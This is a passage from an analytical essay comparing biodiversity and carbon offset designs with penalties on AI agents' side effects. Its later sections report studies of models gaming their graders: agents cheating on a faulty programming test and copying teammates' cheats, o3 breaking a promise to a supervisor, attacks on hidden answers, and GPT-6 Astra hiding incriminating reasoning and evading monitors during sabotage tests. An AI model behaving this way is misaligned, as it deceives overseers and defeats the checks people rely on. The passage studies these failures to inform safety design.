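A multiplier requires a developer to provide more gain than the damage it causes. England's 10% requirement is a small multiplier of 1.1 to 1. The unit of account in England's system also adjusts for habitat that is difficult to create, slow to mature or far from the damage.

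Multipliers are meant to compensate for offsets that deliver less than they promise. If each claimed hectare produces a real gain of q hectares, a developer who offsets each lost hectare with m claimed hectares produces a real gain of m × q, so no net loss requires m to be at least 1/q. The developer needs a ratio of 2 if half of each claimed gain is real and 10 if a tenth is, but no ratio is high enough if none of it is real.

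The evidence for high offset ratios comes from measured outcomes, but it is weak. In the global review, offsets larger than the area destroyed succeeded much more often than the rest, and researchers most often cited a high ratio to explain success. A larger site may directly help some species by reducing crowding while a new population establishes itself. But zu Ermgassen and colleagues had too few cases for a statistical test. They also point out that high ratios may simply be more common in older policies, which regulators have had longer to improve.

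A large offset area helps little if each hectare adds almost nothing. In New South Wales, offsets covered nearly four times the cleared area under one policy and almost five times under a later one, but researchers still expected a long-lasting loss.

Regulators often choose the ratio without much basis. The OECD cites 22 policies with guidance on measurement. Of these, 19 mention multipliers, but only 11 give values, which range from 0 to 30. Queensland once required developers to plant five new koala habitat trees for each one they felled. It reduced the requirement to three in 2014, and Simmonds and colleagues found no apparent scientific justification for the cut.

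Forest carbon projects differ too much for a single ratio to work well. Swinfield's team found that forest projects had claimed 10.7 times the avoided deforestation that the evidence supported, so a buyer would need about 11 average credits to cover one tonne. Applying that ratio to every project would demand far too much from an honest one and too little from the worst ones, which could still sell their credits cheaply because they had done so little to earn them.

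The counterpart for an agent is extra weight on harm. In Richens and colleagues' objective, V = U − λh, utility already counts each harm once, so an agent needs 1 + λ units of benefit to make up for one unit of harm. Their second treatment saves four patients for each one it kills, so the agent withholds it once λ exceeds 3. But an agent that can mend chairs with almost no effort will meet even a 10-to-1 ratio and break the vase anyway.

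### Like-for-like rules and lists of things nobody may trade

A like-for-like rule forbids the bad swaps that a multiplier only makes more expensive. A developer who fells old woodland can't compensate with any amount of grassland. Some governments go further and rule out offsets for whatever they consider irreplaceable. Simmonds and colleagues report that Mozambique's legislation identifies such species and habitats and treats damage to them as a "fatal flaw" in a project.

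A rule can protect only the differences that its unit of account records. Case studies show that when accounts merge things people value separately, some of those things can be lost. In New South Wales, seedlings could make up for mature trees because both counted toward one score. In Florida, trades moved wetlands away from homes that they had protected from floods. The OECD cites research on England's unit of account which found that a 10% gain in units would mean small gains for plant species and negligible ones for birds and butterflies. A developer could therefore meet that target honestly without helping the birds.

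There is much less evidence that strict rules succeed. Few studies have checked whether the wildlife at an offset site resembles what the developer destroyed. Lists of untradeable habitats are also often weaker than they look. The OECD notes that some limits aren't binding and allow exceptions for social or economic benefits, or where a project has no alternative site. These exceptions give developers a reason to argue for an exemption instead of avoiding the habitat.

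Strict matching can also rule out more effective offsets. If a project harms migratory birds, protecting their breeding grounds in another region may help them more than restoring nearby land. South Africa has moved away from strict matching so that offsets can go to its conservation priorities. But a wider choice of offsets makes them cheaper, which gives developers less reason to avoid the damage.

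Relative reachability and attainable utility are the closest to like-for-like rules, since both count changes item by item. They have the same weakness as the habitat unit. The agent running the chemical plant could swap oxygen for poison because both counted as waste. A list of untradeable things corresponds to a ban on certain acts or outcomes. A ban blocks every trade involving a listed item, but it doesn't protect unlisted ones and can rule out a rescue. Even an ordinary penalty on losses almost stopped Tong and colleagues' agent from smashing a vat to free the person inside. The agent experiments never tested whether item-by-item counting prevents harm trading, so the argument that it does is based on the formulas.

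### Gains delivered before the damage

Many offset schemes let a developer destroy habitat now in return for a promise to compensate for it later. According to the OECD, an audit in the German state of Hesse found that 17% of the offset measures it examined had never been carried out, and that 42% of compensation measures were incomplete or of poor quality. In 2017, funds that collect payments from developers around the world held at least $7.1 billion unspent, although the damage had already begun.

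The OECD therefore suggests requiring the offset before developers build. A regulator can then inspect a real wetland instead of a plan, and a developer who fails to deliver the offset cannot build. The rule would also remove the permanent shortfall that slow gains leave in New South Wales.

So far, only argument supports the early-delivery design. The closest evidence comes from American wetland banks, which create or improve wetlands in order to sell credits. Inkinen and colleagues found that most of the new wetland at these banks was additional. But they compared banks with sites where no bank had opened, so their result can't show whether early delivery was the reason.

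Early delivery doesn't prove additionality either. A landowner who restored a marsh for other reasons could later sell it as an offset, and the marsh would pass inspection. Early delivery also doesn't guarantee that the gain will last. England requires developers to maintain new habitat for at least 30 years, but the building that replaced the old habitat may stand for much longer.

The rule's main drawback is delay, because some ecosystems take decades or centuries to recover. A strict version would in effect ban offsets for them. That may be the right outcome for an ancient forest, but it would make the rule hard to pass. For habitats that recover faster, someone has to pay for the restoration before there is a buyer.

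An equivalent penalty would give an agent no credit for repairs it has yet to make. If the agent breaks a vase and plans to mend it, the penalty applies until the vase is mended. Lindner and colleagues' remedy for penalties that treat a safe jump as a fall instead gives the agent credit for what it is likely to do next. Early delivery does not prevent harm trading, however. If gains and losses still cancel, an agent can mend a chair and then break a vase without penalty.

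### Carbon baselines calculated afterwards

A crediting program can measure how much forest disappears on similar land instead of forecasting the loss in advance. In the invented forest project described earlier, this would cut the credited area from 700 hectares to 100, and a project that did nothing would earn no credits.

This removes the reward for an alarming forecast. Having someone other than the developer choose the comparison land also prevents the developer from picking a convenient region.

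The evidence for this design comes from measured outcomes, but only for past projects. Independent evaluators have in effect run this comparison on dozens of forest projects, and it eliminated most of the claimed reductions. In 2024, Pauly and colleagues, several of them from companies that sell forest credits, proposed using such comparisons. The evaluations can't show how developers would behave if their income depended on the comparison.

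They might try to influence it. Suppose farmers whom the project turned away cleared 100 hectares of the comparison forest instead. The comparison forest would lose 500 hectares rather than 400, so the measured saving would double from 100 hectares to 200, while the true saving would fall to zero. Devenish and colleagues excluded land close to the Madagascar offsets for this reason. A payment program would need a similar buffer and a check for clearing beyond it.

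Chance also matters more when money depends on the result, since a small change in the comparison forest can double what a project earns. Developers would have to pay for patrols for years without knowing what they would earn, and an effective project could earn nothing because its comparison land happened to lose little forest that year. Averaging over many comparison areas and several years would reduce this risk but not remove it. Poor satellite data and threats that satellites can't see would still cause errors.

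The AI counterpart is the inaction baseline, which a simulator can calculate exactly by running the same episode without the agent's actions. That baseline made agents put the rescued vase back on the belt, because the penalty applied to any difference from it, including the one they were asked to make. Forest projects have no such incentive, because a program pays them for outperforming the comparison.

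### A cap on the total

While the other designs try to make each credit more accurate, a cap limits the total, so someone has to make up for the bad credits. Kollmuss and colleagues explained how this works in their Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) study of Joint Implementation.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, each country that hosted these projects received a fixed number of allowances, one for every tonne it was allowed to emit, and had to cancel one for every credit it issued. In the study's example, a country has 10,000 allowances and would emit 12,000 tonnes if it took no action. It issues 1,000 credits, which leaves it with 9,000 allowances, and another country uses the credits to emit 1,000 tonnes more.

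If the projects work, the host's emissions fall to 11,000 tonnes, and it must cut another 2,000 to meet its limit. If they achieve nothing, its emissions stay at 12,000, and it must cut 3,000. Either way it ends at 9,000 tonnes, so worthless credits force the host to make deeper cuts elsewhere but don't raise global emissions.

This fails if the host has allowances to spare. The last two columns of the table use an invented limit of 15,000.

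| | No surplus, real credits | No surplus, worthless credits | Surplus, real credits | Surplus, worthless credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Allowances left after issuing 1,000 credits** | 9,000 | 9,000 | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| **Host's emissions after the projects** | 11,000 | 12,000 | 11,000 | 12,000 |
| **Further cuts the host must make** | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| **Change in global emissions due to the credits** | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1,000 |

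More than 95% of the credits came from countries that could expect a large surplus, which Kollmuss and colleagues defined as emissions more than 20% below the limit in the years before it took effect. They judged about three-quarters of all credits unlikely to represent additional reductions, and estimated that the program may have raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes. That estimate assumes countries would never have used their spare allowances. If they would otherwise have used them all in later years, using some to back worthless credits would not have changed total emissions. Kollmuss and colleagues thought it unrealistic that countries would have used them all, since later rules made most of the surplus unusable.

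The finding about countries without a surplus is deduced from the accounting rules, so the case for this design also rests on argument alone. The deduction assumes that the host country reports its emissions honestly and meets its limit. Credit quality across countries only loosely fits the idea that a binding cap encourages care. Germany had no large surplus, and Kollmuss and colleagues rated 97% of its credits highly. They had serious doubts about more than 80% of the credits from Russia and Ukraine, which had large surpluses. But Poland also had a surplus, and they rated 70% of its credits highly.

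A developer can still game the program under a cap, but the loss falls on the host country instead of the atmosphere, so the country has a reason to check the developer's figures. The cap also shifts the dispute to how high the limit should be, since a government that negotiates a generous limit has less need to check those figures.

The biodiversity version is a minimum for each species or ecosystem. Under a proposal that the OECD describes, an ecosystem below its target would have to grow, one at the target would have to stay there, and one above it could shrink to the target in exceptional cases. A developer's obligation would follow from these rules rather than from a forecast of decline, which the developer could exaggerate. But Simmonds and colleagues knew of no policy in force that systematically tied net gain to targets like these.

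For an agent, the simplest counterpart is the limited impact budget that Amodei and colleagues suggested. The adjustable penalty in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* is closer to an enforced cap, because it is adjusted toward a target overall rate of violations. Both require someone to measure the total without relying on the agent's own account. The Kyoto system relied on national emission reports for this measurement. An agent can still choose which harms to cause within the limit.

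| Design | Manipulation it blocks | Best support | What it leaves open | Nearest AI counterpart | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed baseline** | Exaggerating future decline | Case studies | Credit for natural recovery; exemptions | Starting-state baseline | No reward for preventing loss; in agents, interference |
| **Multiplier** | Covering damage with gains that are only partly real | Measured outcomes, but weak | Gains that are worth nothing | Extra weight on harm | Honest providers pay too; agents may withhold help |
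| **Like-for-like and no-trade rules** | Swapping one kind of harm for another kind of benefit | Case studies | Swaps within a category; exceptions | Item-by-item counting; prohibitions | Fewer useful trades; agents may refuse a rescue |
| **Gains before damage** | Promising gains and not delivering them | Argument alone | Gains that would have happened anyway | No credit for future repairs | Long delays; agents pay for safe intermediate steps |
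| **Carbon baseline calculated afterwards** | Inflating the forecast | Measured outcomes, for past projects only | Poor or contaminated comparisons | Inaction baseline | Uncertain income; in agents, undoing |
| **Cap on the total** | Passing the cost of bad credits to the atmosphere | Argument alone | A limit set too high; trades within the limit | Impact budget or target violation rate | The host pays for bad credits; agents need independent monitoring |

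## How far findings about companies apply to trained agents

The AI counterparts in the table are useful only if agents respond to an account roughly as companies do. In some ways they do, but the differences affect which findings about companies apply to agents.

### What companies and agents have in common

In both settings, the party being measured gains from a favourable number. Developers in New South Wales owed less land because the policy assumed rapid decline, and an agent keeps more reward when its deviation is small. The number also covers only part of the goal. A count of hectares leaves out the parrots that lived there, and a distance between two states leaves out why anyone wanted the vase rescued. Outside a simulator, both measurements rely on a baseline that nobody can observe.

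Companies and trained agents can both game the account without bad intentions. An honest developer in New South Wales could provide too little habitat just by following the rules, and the conveyor-belt agents put the vase back without any concept of a penalty. The best reason to compare the two is that a faulty rule can produce the same result whether a manager or a learning algorithm responds to it.

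### Where they differ

A designer can rerun a simulation to get an exact baseline and a log of every action, while regulators have neither for a forest. Inflated forecasts explain much of the over-crediting of forest projects, and an agent in a simulator can't cause the same problem because the baseline doesn't depend on a forecast.

The agents that put the vase back had an exact baseline, so better measurement doesn't help when the rule penalises a change that people want. The carbon studies mostly show what happens when the baseline is wrong, so they apply more to agents in real offices, where someone has to estimate what would have happened without the agents, than to agents in simulators. The findings about swaps between things that a unit counts as equal, such as seedlings for old trees, apply in both places, because an exact baseline doesn't change what the unit leaves out.

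Logs are also less reliable when a model can influence what it writes in them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to carry out certain sabotage tasks, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors.

A trained agent may search for loopholes more thoroughly than a company does. Each DeepMind gridworld agent had 10,000 episodes to find the behavior that earned the most reward. A forest developer usually sets a baseline once every 10 years and has a reputation to protect, and some apparently claimed less than the rules allowed. An agent has no such restraint unless its designer builds it in, so the record of companies probably understates the risk that agents will exploit loopholes.

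Lindner and colleagues expect a penalty to discourage all action more strongly as agents predict the consequences of their actions in more detail. Making an agent worse at prediction would not solve this, because the agent needs to predict side effects to avoid them. A habitat unit stays the same regardless of the developer's skill, but an advanced agent might change how it represents the world, and the designer would then lose control over how finely the penalty divides the world.

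Politics explains much of the offset record, and that explanation doesn't carry over to an agent in training, because the agent can't lobby. Maron and colleagues blame conflicting interests for the slow improvement in offset policies. They argue that if lack of knowledge were the only obstacle, the policies would have improved more, since most of the solutions have been familiar for over a decade. Developers want offsets to be cheap, but proper monitoring and enforcement make up a substantial part of the cost. The Australian state of Victoria lowered its goal from a net gain to no net loss.

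A training program subtracts the penalty at every step and needs no inspector. Offset failures caused by weak enforcement therefore overstate the risk for agents, and a rule that failed because nobody checked compliance might work well in training. But strict enforcement makes a badly written rule worse, because the program applies the mistake every time. The company training the agent also faces commercial pressure and could set the penalty's scale factor low to keep its product useful, much as governments have weakened offset rules to help builders.

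Many offsets also involve a separate seller. According to Maron and colleagues, a developer may provide an offset itself, buy units from someone else, or pay into a fund that takes over the obligation. A developer that buys units must pay for each one, and the seller can refuse. An agent causes the harm and supplies the benefit itself, so a trade takes only effort and doesn't need anyone else's agreement. In this respect, an agent is most like a company that arranges its own offsets, as the mine in Madagascar did.

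However, a trained agent has no credits to sell, which removes one danger. The refrigerant plants had a reason to keep making waste because they could sell the credits, whereas an agent under a no-net-loss penalty gains nothing by producing further benefits once the penalty reaches zero.

### How current models respond to being scored

Two studies from 2026 tested whether language models pursue a good score at the expense of what people want, but neither tested a penalty on net change.

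A model that aims to please its grader, the process that scores its work, is hard to tell from one that aims to do what its developer intends, because the two act alike whenever the grader rewards the right thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The documents described these preferences but not how models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

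The team applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing a coding task. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
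|---|---|---|---|
| **Early in training** | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| **Late in training** | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it saw any of the documents. The main change was that it became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

Højmark and colleagues also tested models on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader's preference more on average, but the increase was small or uncertain in some. Training that taught another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on coding tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. For a third model, Kimi K2.5, the increase was only from 2 to 15. The evidence that the tendency grows during ordinary training comes from a single run and mostly short programming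 tasks.

The gridworld agents had to learn by trial and error to undo the effects of their actions. But a model that acts on its beliefs about how it will be scored might exploit a flawed penalty the first time it encounters one.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied cheating in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, about four-fifths of which ran on the same OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the faulty test.

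Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier work. When the record showed a cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where the record didn't show whether work had passed, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

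Some agents cheated without an example to copy. Of 68 lone agents told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty record and weren't told this. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

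Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results also depended on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

OpenAI found a similar contrast between two of its models. It gave them extremely hard security problems, hid a second answer in the testing system, and counted attacks on the hiding places as cheating. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on those places in 55.4% of attempts, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this doesn't show Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

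These studies show that some current models exploit the way they are scored, and that others given the same opportunity don't. They are weaker evidence about undoing or harm trading, because an agent that writes code just to pass a faulty test gets credit for work it hasn't done. This is closer to over-crediting than to compensating for a harm with an unrelated benefit.

### Whether developers use these penalties

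OpenAI's accounts of its training describe written principles, worked examples and grading, with penalties for particular kinds of misconduct. They don't mention a general penalty on net change, but they are too brief to rule one out, and other companies may train their models differently.

OpenAI uses many varied examples to teach Astra the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says a model should fill in the missing details of a task "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". This requires the model to use judgement, but nobody has to calculate a distance from a baseline. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), alignment work on Astra ranged from choosing its early training data to grading its behaviour during reinforcement learning. Vaid notes that developers also train language models to produce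 work that human evaluators prefer.

Some of this training targets side effects, but only particular kinds. OpenAI penalises cheating and unauthorised actions when they come up in training tasks. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a narrower measure for a coding agent. OpenAI's coding models had been more likely to attempt actions that destroy data when they came across a user's edits. OpenAI therefore trained the new model alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them.

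A general penalty on changes from the starting state could have encouraged the agent to revert the user's edits, since that would bring the files closer to their original state. In the same way, taking the customer's sushi kept the dish as it was at the start.

OpenAI also trains Astra to follow a policy that requires the user's approval before certain actions, such as purchases. In deliberately difficult office tasks, Astra caused unintended outcomes 3.4% of the time without the policy and 3.0% with it. The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol were 18.8% and 8.0%. Approval rules don't rely on netting, since doing something useful elsewhere doesn't entitle an agent to make an unauthorised purchase.

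*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tests a penalty on language-model agents that do favours for one another, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. The penalty applied to harmful favours, not to a net total. It reduced the rate of harm among favours designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so some of the safety came from helping less. Automatic feedback about the damage from earlier actions seemed to help agents keep granting favours in safer ways.

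Other methods act on a model that is already trained. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* applies its penalty when the model chooses between actions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* mentions a guard called POLAR, which blocks actions that are hard to reverse.

Perverse offsetting caused by a general penalty is therefore mainly a risk for future systems. The more immediate risk is netting within an overall score, where points for success can offset deductions for misconduct. Suppose a grader gives a coding agent 5 points for finishing a task and deducts 2 for an unauthorised change. If the agent can finish only by making the change, it gains 3 points by doing so. A separate check that fails any run with an unauthorised change would prevent this trade. OpenAI doesn't explain in its accounts how its graders weigh misconduct against success, so outsiders can't tell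 whether such trades raise an agent's score.

General penalties may become more attractive as companies give agents longer and less predictable tasks, because targeted rules cover only the harms someone thought to list.
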